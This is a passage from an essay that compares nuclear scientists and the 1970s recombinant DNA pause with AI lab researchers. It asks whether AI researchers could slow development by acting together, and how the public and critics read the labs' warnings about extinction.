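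The petition went up the chain of command to Groves, who disliked Szilard and did not send it to the Secretary of War until August. An assistant to the Secretary filed it as "Secret", and neither the Secretary nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The signers were powerless over the use of a bomb that already existed, but they had had far more power while the army still needed their labour to make it. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later said he did not think anybody had opposed making the bomb. When officials asked his panel of senior scientists about using the bomb, the panel answered that being scientists gave them no special competence to decide.

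### What Oppenheimer found "technically sweet"

The best-known explanation of why scientists build dangerous things is Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. Geoffrey Hinton used to paraphrase it. Oppenheimer was talking mainly about the hydrogen bomb, which he had at first opposed. He made the remark in April 1954, while testifying before a board that was deciding whether he could keep his security clearance (reprinted in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

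In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the government on nuclear weapons. It unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, whose destructive power had no inherent limit, even though its members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

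In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Oppenheimer wondered whether someone else should chair the committee, but colleagues advised him not to resign and the officials in charge urged him to stay. By his account, the committee kept advising on how to build the weapon and never raised the moral questions again.

In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer testified that he could hardly imagine his committee's 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known then what it knew by 1951. He said people argue about what to do with something technically sweet "only after you have had your technical success". His accusers claimed he had obstructed the bomb, so it helped him to say that a good design had won him over. Still, it does him little credit to admit that an elegant design could change a moral judgement,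 and his account matches the curiosity Rotblat had found at Los Alamos.

Oppenheimer also said it had probably been "wholly beyond our power" to stop the Russians from building such a weapon. He may well have been right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But Oppenheimer added that this had not been clear to his committee in 1949. He came to see the Soviet weapon as inevitable only later, so that belief can't have been his reason for staying on as an adviser in 1950.

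Teller had held that belief from the start. In October 1945, he wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, it was "out of our powers to prevent it", and that they could only delay it by some years (quoted in Galison and Bernstein, *In any light*). But Teller was the weapon's keenest advocate, so he was hardly building it out of resignation. Delaying a dangerous technology by some years also matters a great deal. Dario Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk from AI.

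Teller was not easy to replace. Oppenheimer called him the principal inventor of the hydrogen bomb, and doubted that America would have had it by 1954 without the good ideas of 1951. If Teller had believed that his own work made no difference, he would have been badly wrong, though most of the engineers who worked out the details may have been right to believe it about theirs.

The physicists could refuse to help, but only the president could cancel the programme. At a frontier lab, the people who fear the technology are sometimes the ones who can cancel a training run. An AI executive can't say, as Oppenheimer could, that he advised against the work and the government overruled him.

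Hans Bethe more closely resembles today's worried researchers, because he warned the public about the hydrogen bomb and then helped to build it. He published his criticism of the programme early in 1950 and began to work on thermonuclear reactions that summer. He later testified that once the weapon looked possible, he felt America should have it first (Atomic Archive, *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). This race argument is again a claim about what one's country could achieve.

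Bethe's later career also shows that someone can publicly criticize an industry while earning money from it. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses a history of Cold War science by Benjamin Wilson. Bethe and another physicist, Richard Garwin, became famous for an article in *Scientific American* that opposed a new weapon. Wilson found that their first draft had supported it, and that both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time, which the public didn't know. People generally know that AI researchers hold shares in their companies, so they can at least take that into account when they hear a warning.

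### How life at Livermore made the work feel right

By the 1980s people had known for decades what nuclear weapons could do, and an ocean no longer protected the people who designed them. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against the arms race, wanted to know what sort of person would design such weapons for a living. In 1987 he moved to Livermore, a town near San Francisco with a large weapons laboratory. He was allowed into only the laboratory's cafeteria, so for more than two years he shared houses with its staff, went to their churches and bars, played on their sports teams and wrote down their life stories.

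In the recorded talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson says he expected the scientists to be right-wing Republicans but found more liberals than conservatives. About 70 percent of those he interviewed were active Christians. When he asked why they had taken the job, they said little about politics and talked mostly about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the supercomputers and the lasers. One man had protested against the Vietnam War and then finished his doctorate when jobs were scarce. Gusterson told the New York Times in Dreifus's *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (2002) that this man decided designing conventional weapons would kill people, but designing nuclear weapons would save lives by deterring war.

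The laboratory then gave its recruits much to care about besides politics. A new designer served as an apprentice until he got a nuclear test of his own. Designers competed for the few places on the test schedule, and a leading one might spend 18 months preparing for a single explosion. In the last weeks he might work 80 hours a week and sleep in his office. If the bomb went off with the force he had predicted, he knew he had understood the physics. Gusterson thinks each success also persuaded the designers, at a deeper level, that they controlled the weapons. A researcher who correctly predicts an AI model's test score before training it may get a similar feeling of control, even though predicting a score is very different from controlling the model.

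The designers' language also helped them keep building weapons. Gusterson told the campaigner Helen Caldicott that they called a bomb a "device" and said people would be "carbonized", never "burned".

Few of the nuclear weapons scientists Gusterson interviewed felt much conflict. They told him that nobody would ever use the weapons and that they didn't have nightmares about nuclear war. But when he asked about ethics, one after another told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because their colleagues didn't think about it the way they did. Many had thought about the question alone, and people who believe nobody else has considered it are unlikely to raise it with each other.

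Feelings of powerlessness play only a small part in this account. The designers did see nuclear weapons as inevitable, since they assumed nobody could uninvent them. An engineer at Los Alamos, quoted in Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence*, thought America was trapped in the arms race and overcame her reservations because other countries were going "full tilt". Leaving was also harder than it would be for an AI researcher because, as MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* points out, designers couldn't show another employer much of their secret work. But most of them thought they were preventing a third world war, so they didn't need powerlessness as an excuse for staying.

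Gusterson met many of his subjects through their colleagues, who may have been less likely to introduce him to doubters, and some doubters had left. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) describes a scientist who watched an early test in the open air, crouched in terror and wet himself. The memory eventually led him to stop working on such weapons. By the 1980s the tests took place underground, and designers saw only needles flickering on their instruments.

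Gusterson's own change is harder to explain by selection. He arrived with bad dreams about nuclear war and lost them during his fieldwork, although he wasn't building bombs and had no career at the laboratory to protect. Living among people who were at ease with the bomb was apparently enough to end them. If that can happen to an activist, it can happen to a worried engineer who joins a calm team at an AI company.

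The comparison with weapons designers is weaker for AI researchers who stay frightened. A Livermore designer could know what his weapon would do to a city and still expect it never to be used, whereas AI companies build models to use them. The designers also had good, secure salaries but no shares that would make them rich if the laboratory grew.

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which shows that the tests these weapons scientists lived for were not inevitable. The scientists took it badly, and one put a sign on his door that read "Will work for food". Their anxiety eased when the Clinton administration agreed to buy them lasers and supercomputers to simulate the explosions, which cost more than the old tests. A government might likewise find it easier to end large AI training runs if it gave the researchers equally interesting work.

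### Why the biologists stopped

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford alarmed some of them by planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus causes tumours in some animals. By 1974 biologists could put almost any gene into a microbe, and nobody knew whether the result might start an epidemic.

That April, Berg met a few leading scientists at MIT to discuss what to do. In July, Berg, Baltimore and nine others published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* explains that one type involved animal tumour viruses and the other could make bacteria more poisonous or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but according to the National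 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and concluded over some loud objections that the research should go on under strict guidelines.

The field was small, and its leaders knew one another. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the key method. The race argument was weak because the people most likely to win any race had agreed to wait. Most of the researchers lived on university salaries and public grants, and no industry yet had money to lose. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, until 1976.

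The request was also easy to obey. A biologist could tell whether her experiment was on the list, and if it was, she could do a different one in the meantime. The pause lasted about seven months, so even an ambitious researcher lost little by waiting. She also had little reason to feel powerless, because she could put off one experiment without losing her job, and once the leaders had spoken, she didn't have to stop alone.

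Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, adds that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm themselves, even though it set back their own work, and had let reporters watch them argue. Critics complained that the meeting left out biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people. Berg answers that these were still far off, but omitting them surely made agreement easier. The pause also covered only research done openly. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret germ weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

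The feared epidemics never came, even after hundreds of millions of experiments. The scientists could not have known that in 1974, so it was reasonable to pause for only seven months to find out more.

Berg doubted that the same approach would settle later disputes, in which economic interests and moral disagreements were much stronger. Economic interests are extremely strong in frontier AI, where a single company may be worth more than a trillion dollars. Dangerous experiments are also harder to list in advance, because researchers may discover a worrying ability only after training the model. Nobody can say when safety research will be finished.

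A pause should be easier to arrange for AI in one way: only a handful of companies have enough chips to train the strongest models, so fewer parties would have to agree than in 1974. The nearest equivalent to Berg's letter would ask these companies to put off one kind of work, such as letting AI systems train their own successors, for a fixed number of months. It would define that work clearly enough for an engineer to recognise it when her manager assigned it.

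## What can researchers change when they act together?

The replacement argument gets weaker when many people leave at once. In the earlier worked example, one departure among 5,000 researchers delayed a dangerous system by only 21 minutes, because someone slightly less productive took over the job. Suppose 1,000 researchers stop work together. If the labs could replace them all with slightly less productive people, the system would arrive about 15 days late. But the labs may not find 1,000 such people. If they find only 200, each as good as the person they replace, the delay is about four and a half months, or more than three hours for each person who stopped. Under Redwood Research's formula, which attributes much of the progress to computing power, the delay is still nearly seven weeks.

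So Hanna could be right that her own departure would hardly matter but wrong about what she and her colleagues could do together. No frontier lab has had a walkout over safety on anything like that scale. Researchers acting together have mostly signed letters, and none of the best-known letters resembles Berg's request that biologists put off certain experiments.

### The drone contract at Google

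In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees, about 5 percent of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to drop the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, Google let the contract expire and published AI principles, promising not to develop weapons or surveillance tools that violated international norms.

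Five percent of the staff got most of what they asked for, partly because it cost Google little. The contract was initially worth about $9 million, although executives hoped it would lead to much larger ones, and Google's annual revenue was above $100 billion. The Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, to continue analyzing drone footage. So the replacement argument, that someone else will do the work if you refuse, was largely right about Google, though it was wrong about Google's employees.

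Google's 2018 promise lasted less than seven years. Google had written it, so it could delete the passage on weapons and surveillance without asking anyone. It did so in February 2025, when two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI. By then it had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. The next month, some 200 Google DeepMind staff signed a letter against military contracts, but the letter had no visible effect.

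### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. By November 22 most of the board had left and Altman was chief executive again, a job he still holds three years later.

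The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave showed more power over a frontier lab than any other group of employees has, but they used it to restore a chief executive, not to make the company more careful. They also had advantages that a campaign for a slowdown would lack. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, so their threat was credible and carried little risk. The crisis endangered a pending sale of employee shares at a valuation of $86 billion, which gave them a financial reason to act. They all worked for one company, and each could watch the number of signatures rise. Researchers who refused to build the next model would endanger the value of their own shares, and no rival would hire hundreds of people to help them slow development.

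### Letters across the labs

Only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and six of them stayed anonymous. According to AI for Less Suffering, they wanted companies to give up agreements that stop people from criticising the companies over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

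OpenAI had dropped its own agreements a few weeks earlier. The California law that took effect in January 2026 met some of the remaining demands, including one for an anonymous reporting channel inside the largest developers, though it doesn't protect someone who takes confidential information to the press. Lawmakers had other reasons to pass it, so the 13 deserve only part of the credit, but a law is harder to undo than a company's principles. A larger group had less success in September 2024, when more than a hundred current and former lab employees asked California's governor to sign a safety bill for the most powerful models and he vetoed it.

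In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to refuse the same uses. The employees wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

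OpenAI soon signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the terms ruled out both uses, and it tightened the wording on surveillance after public criticism. The signers may have made it harder for OpenAI to accept looser terms, but they did not stop it from taking work that Anthropic had refused to do under the government's conditions.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest of these letters, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The signers say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They ask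 the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

The signers do not say what these tools are. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to every company at the same time, and a way to verify that a slowdown is happening.

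They also do not ask anyone to slow down now, name a danger that should trigger a slowdown, or mention extinction. They promise nothing about their own work, so an engineer who signed could start a large training run the same day without breaking her word.

Most of the signatures came within days. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the count at launch, and by August 2 it had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. It was still usually reported as "more than 1,300" in September. The shares of each workforce on the first evening, which Andrew Trask calculated with staff numbers from LinkedIn, appear in Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*:

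| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 percent |

The staff numbers include salespeople and recruiters, so the shares among researchers are probably higher. They are much higher among research leaders. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki and the chief research officer of OpenAI, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, and several of Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence among the big American developers, Elon Musk's xAI.

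The list also includes people who do capability work. The copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, names Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, and at least five people who work on pretraining at OpenAI, one of whom leads its pretraining systems. It also names Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later. Geoff Penington of OpenAI commented that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

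However, a signature is poor evidence of how frightened someone is. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to survive it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes several such disagreements.

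Nate Soares accused the signers of "softpedaling" a danger that bridge engineers would never describe so mildly. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger is greater than the letter suggests, but thought its wording was about as strong as it could be without losing signatories. Both arguments are persuasive. Wording that suits both Gao and Sawyer can show that the labs' staff want a way to slow AI development, but it can't commit any of them to using it.

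Signing the letter took less courage than it might seem, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff and management were asking a third party for help, so the letter is weak evidence of what employees could win against their employer's wishes. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. They may have worried about future employers, strangers online, or the government that issues their visas.

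### What came of it

Outsiders were the first to respond with detailed plans. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that America might begin with rules for its own companies and extend them to other countries later. They argued that this would also slow China, because Chinese developers, who learn from American models and steal American methods, would have less to copy.

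In September Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for the title of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Without outside evaluators, nobody could check that a company was keeping a promise to slow down, though evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for Congress either, and that pacing doesn't mean stopping.

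On September 29, the heads of the big AI companies went to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators, independent oversight by boards and other controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord has no legal force. Amodei called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. That autumn the administration also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, the closest the government has come to the international effort the signers wanted.

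In October Altman took his staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would soon find out how hard it is to get every developer to agree on one. In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked the labs to agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

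By early December, company leaders were publicly discussing how to slow down, and METR's evaluators were working inside Anthropic. But none of these plans yet required a lab to delay training its next model. It is unclear how much the letter contributed, because the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the same executives and would probably have pushed them in the same direction without it. The letter did give chief executives a word, "pacing", that they could use without asking anyone to stop.

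### How scarce researchers use their leverage

Employees may have had more influence over OpenAI's politics than over its models. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who openly criticise company strategy and are so hard to replace that executives have to listen. Brockman scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had attacked. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill for independent audits in California. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies now have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

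OpenAI says its policy follows from what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives were adapting anyway, because AI had become unpopular and safety failures had drawn more scrutiny. Once some regulation looks inevitable, a company benefits from helping to write it. This probably explains much of the support for state bills. It explains Brockman's reversal less well, since a company that expects regulation has even more reason to want political allies. Lovely also credits the employees.

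The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. That may be true, and a lab that guards dangerous models has to punish leaks. But colleagues deciding whether to speak up can't easily tell whether the three were punished for leaking or for dissent, so the firings may have discouraged both.

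Researchers have leverage before they are hired, too. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has a reason to believe this, since it supports his case for founding Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem like a good fit, which would mislead rival companies about what recruits want. If the effect is real, a few dozen sought-after candidates can change a company's habits by giving the same reason for turning down its offers.

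All this leverage will shrink as AI takes over more of the research, so employees who want to use it to prevent that shift have to act while they still have enough of it.

### Why acting together is hard

If everyone at OpenAI stopped work, Google and Anthropic could still carry on, which is why Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement among the American labs would leave out China. Agreements between competitors to hold back a product can also break antitrust law. Amodei and Penington both mention such legal obstacles, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need the government's support.

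Employees face a similar problem inside a single company. The first person to refuse an assignment takes a much bigger risk than the three-hundredth, because a manager can fire one engineer without missing a deadline. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on who is willing to go first. In a group of a hundred researchers who all want to stop, suppose the first would stop alone, the second once one other person had, the third once two others had, and so on. All hundred would stop. But if the second researcher waited for two others instead of one, nobody would follow the first, and ninety-nine people would go on working.

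The two groups have almost identical opinions, but someone watching the second would conclude that one person was eccentric and the other ninety-nine were content. The researchers might make the same mistake. The weapons designers Gusterson studied each thought that their colleagues didn't share their worries about ethics, and an AI engineer who hears no objections at lunch may assume that nobody has any.

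A letter can correct that mistake. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. For an opinion to be common knowledge, each person must hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know she does too. An Anthropic engineer can now see that at least 500 of her colleagues want a way to slow down, though not how many would give up anything for it.

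### "I will stop if enough others do"

A conditional pledge could let researchers find out whether enough of their colleagues would stop work with them. Each researcher would promise to stop a certain kind of work on a certain date, but only if enough others made the same promise. A trusted outsider, such as a law firm, would check that each signer works at a lab and keep the names secret. If enough people had signed by the deadline, the outsider would publish all the names at once. Otherwise, it would destroy the list, so no employer would learn who had signed.

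This means nobody has to go first. In the second group of a hundred, if everyone stops at once, everyone's condition is met, even that of the cautious researcher who wanted two others to stop. If they act one after another, they never all stop. A pledge can also set a separate minimum for each lab, such as 30 percent of the capability researchers at each of the three largest, so that nobody's refusal just gives a rival the lead. That would answer the race argument for those three labs, but not for developers in China.

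The pledge would have to define clearly which work researchers will refuse and say when it can resume. "Dangerous research" is too vague for an engineer to know when she is breaking her promise, but "training runs that AI agents design and supervise" might be clear enough. Some people would still break the pledge. By 2016, 20,000 libertarians had promised to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed up, but six years later only about 6,000 had moved. If only a third of the researchers who pledged kept their word, they might be left exposed in the way the pledge was meant to prevent. Refusing work may be easier than moving house, but people can lose more by it, and American labour law protects strikes over pay and conditions more clearly than strikes over what a company makes.

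OpenAI's staff did something similar to this method in 2023, but their threat depended on what the board did, not on how many colleagues joined. They made the threat openly and never had to carry it out. The campaign around Yudkowsky and Soares's book has used a pledge that does depend on numbers, asking members of the public to promise to march in Washington if 100,000 others will.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI has never publicly invoked this promise. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a more systematic scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses some of its research and tells its competitors, who then pause theirs. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought that labs should pause development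 if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so the obstacle is evidently not a lack of agreement in principle.

None of the letters described here contains a pledge to stop capability work if enough others do. Some researchers may have exchanged such promises privately, and if their numbers fell short, outsiders would never hear of it. As a first step well short of a strike, an organiser could ask the 1,300 signatories to tell a trusted outsider, in confidence, how many colleagues would have to stop before they would. The outsider would publish only the totals, which would show everyone whether a group large enough to matter already existed.

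### What this offers Hanna, Anil and Ruth

Hanna thinks her own departure would change nothing, and the cases remove much of that excuse for staying, but not all of it. Employees acting together have ended a contract, restored a chief executive and probably stopped a large donation. They have not delayed a model, because they have not yet tried withholding their work to do it. If powerlessness is what keeps people like her at a lab, they should readily accept a credible offer to act together. More than a thousand people accepted an offer that required almost no sacrifice, but nobody seems to have made them one that required a large sacrifice, so we don't know how many would find another reason to stay.

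Anil, who could delay the next model but depends on his employer for his visa, would be safer acting with colleagues than alone. A company can't fire 700 people it needs, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff had jobs waiting elsewhere. But he would have less protection than colleagues who can afford to be out of work, because he could lose his right to stay in the country even if the campaign succeeded. He would need the organisers to find him a visa sponsor before he signed anything more demanding than a letter, or he could sign in secret, as many others did.

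Ruth runs research at a frontier lab and thinks that nobody can stop the technology. At least four people with jobs like hers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They would have had little reason to ask for brakes if they were certain that none could work, though they might have signed to please their staff. Together they direct much of the world's frontier research. Schulman suggested that the labs start designing the brakes themselves, before the government gets involved. The law and their competitors limit what these executives can agree on, but those who signed can no longer say they don't know whether their counterparts want an agreement.

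## What have the public and politicians concluded from it?

Outsiders see little of the bargaining between researchers and their employers. They hear people at the labs warn that AI could kill everyone, then see the same people release another model. Some commentators think the researchers don't mean what they say. Others think the warnings are sincere but disagree about whether the researchers are doing wrong, are deluded about the danger, or feel trapped.

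The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, argues that the labs are in the wrong whether or not they believe their own warnings. He imagines Ford publishing a slick report that says its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same in *When AI builds itself*. If a company believes its product could destroy the economy or the species, he writes, it must stop at once and use everything it has to stop the other labs too. If it doesn't believe this, it is frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders, a practice he calls "doom trolling".

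### The warnings as marketing

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Evan Hubinger's September 2026 post agreeing with Jacob Coxon as either a communications gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from listing its shares, and a warning that AI might end the world could attract investors by implying that the technology is extremely powerful.

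Other sceptics suspect the labs of wanting regulation that would hurt their rivals. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to get rules that would burden the open-source models they would rather not compete with. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". One of Newport's readers argued that a start-up can buy chips but would struggle to pay for a legal department that specialises in proving its models won't take over the world. Another reader doubted the legal expense would matter much, because the cost of chips already keeps most competitors out.

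The AI labs did not invent the fear of AI to sell their products, because the fear is older than the labs. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that Eliezer Yudkowsky has been publishing papers about the danger since at least 2008. DeepMind opened in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Goedecke doesn't share the fear, and says the whole idea seems "too silly to credit". But he thinks people who have spelled out a belief for two decades, starting when it was complete science fiction, deserve to be treated as sincere.

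Some of them have also risked or given up a lot of money, as Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon did. Academics who own no shares in AI companies give the same warnings. This is good evidence that many researchers are sincere, but weaker evidence that chief executives are, since they have given up much less.

Another reason to doubt that talk of extinction sells products is that Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have mostly not copied it, and Yann LeCun mocked such fears in public while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Companies have also tended to talk about extinction less as they grew. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but by 2025 he was mostly describing its benefits. Dario Amodei published his most hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024, when Anthropic badly needed investors. The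 campaign group Public Citizen describes a similar change across the industry, from years of warnings about catastrophe to heavy spending on lobbying and winning people over.

That pattern broke down in 2026, when Amodei and Altman both called for a slower pace. A cynic can fairly point out that Amodei did so about ten weeks before Anthropic listed its shares. But the Hugging Face break-in that summer had given both men a new reason to worry.

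One of Newport's readers compared the labs with the oil companies, which knew by the 1970s that their product was dangerous and hid it. Another replied that AI companies publicize the danger for the same purpose, to raise the value of their stock. But if both silence and warnings count as proof of greed, it is hard to see what an honest company could say. Marketing may well explain how some executives choose their words, but it doesn't explain well why a researcher would say publicly, weeks before his employer's share listing, that the company has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build.

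### Sincere but wrong to carry on

Many critics believe the researchers' warnings and condemn them for building AI anyway. Current Affairs makes this argument in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. The magazine also warns that AI risks many other kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it causes extinction. It asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future, which puts part of the blame on everyone who lets them carry on.

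Newport was even angrier the day after Coxon resigned. He titled his post *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. He wrote that employees of an American company were claiming to be building a weapon of mass destruction that they would probably set off by accident, and that the employees had no interest in stopping.

Newport also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could tomorrow stop working on the AI agents he considers dangerous and lose almost no revenue. An AI agent is an ordinary program that sends a language model a goal and a description of the situation, carries out the action the model outputs, and repeats. He thinks the danger comes from a small class of agents that companies give hacking tools, few safety checks and several days without supervision.

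This underestimates what the companies would have to give up, because customers will pay a great deal for an agent that can work alone for days. It also mistakes Hubinger's fear. In a passage Thompson quotes, Hubinger says he worries about superintelligence arising when AI improves itself, and a lab could pursue that without giving any agent hacking tools.

The comparison with Ford has a similar weakness. Ford can end production of a truck that catches fire, but if Anthropic stops, other labs may still build what it feared, which is the race argument. Newport's answer is that a sincere company should try to stop its rivals as well as itself. Even a company that can't stop alone can ask governments to stop everyone, and critics can fairly judge it by how hard it asks.

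His advice to companies that don't believe in the danger is harder to defend. He wants them to behave like normal consumer businesses, explain what their tools are good for and affirm that they don't intend to cause existential damage. But outsiders can't tell which companies believe in the danger. If a frightened company followed this advice and kept building, it would be doing what the oil companies did.

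### Sincere but deluded

Newport thinks the abilities of agents built on language models are too uneven for them to become superintelligent on their own. So he needs another explanation for why intelligent people say they are building something that could end the world. He guesses that it is an "ideology" of technological salvation, a term he takes from the science writer Adam Becker. On this account, Altman, Amodei and many of their employees see themselves as prophets and superintelligence as a god that will either heal the world or destroy it.

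If Newport is right, such people would find it natural to build the technology while fearing it. His explanation also fits the optimism that Jasmine Sun often heard from researchers at the labs. But hoping for great benefits is not in itself a delusion, and a researcher who expects a cure for cancer and fears a catastrophe may have thought about both.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has told a story about its own genius so successfully that it now believes the story itself. In this story, only a few brilliant men understand the technology, it is dangerous because they are so brilliant, and its progress is as inevitable as a law of nature. Ball complains mainly about how other people respond. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow.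 Oh my god." Ball is dismayed that journalists hardly asked where such claims come from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

He is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction. His history is less convincing. He writes that the industry imposed the story, but also mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man worked for an AI company. The age of the fear undermines the charge of marketing, but it doesn't refute Ball's charge of delusion, because people can be sincerely wrong for decades. To show that the researchers are deluded, a critic has to show that the danger is much smaller than they think. Newport at least offers a technical reason to think it is. Ball says the real argument is about how the industry frames the matter, not about probabilities, which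 leaves the size of the danger open.

### Sincere but trapped

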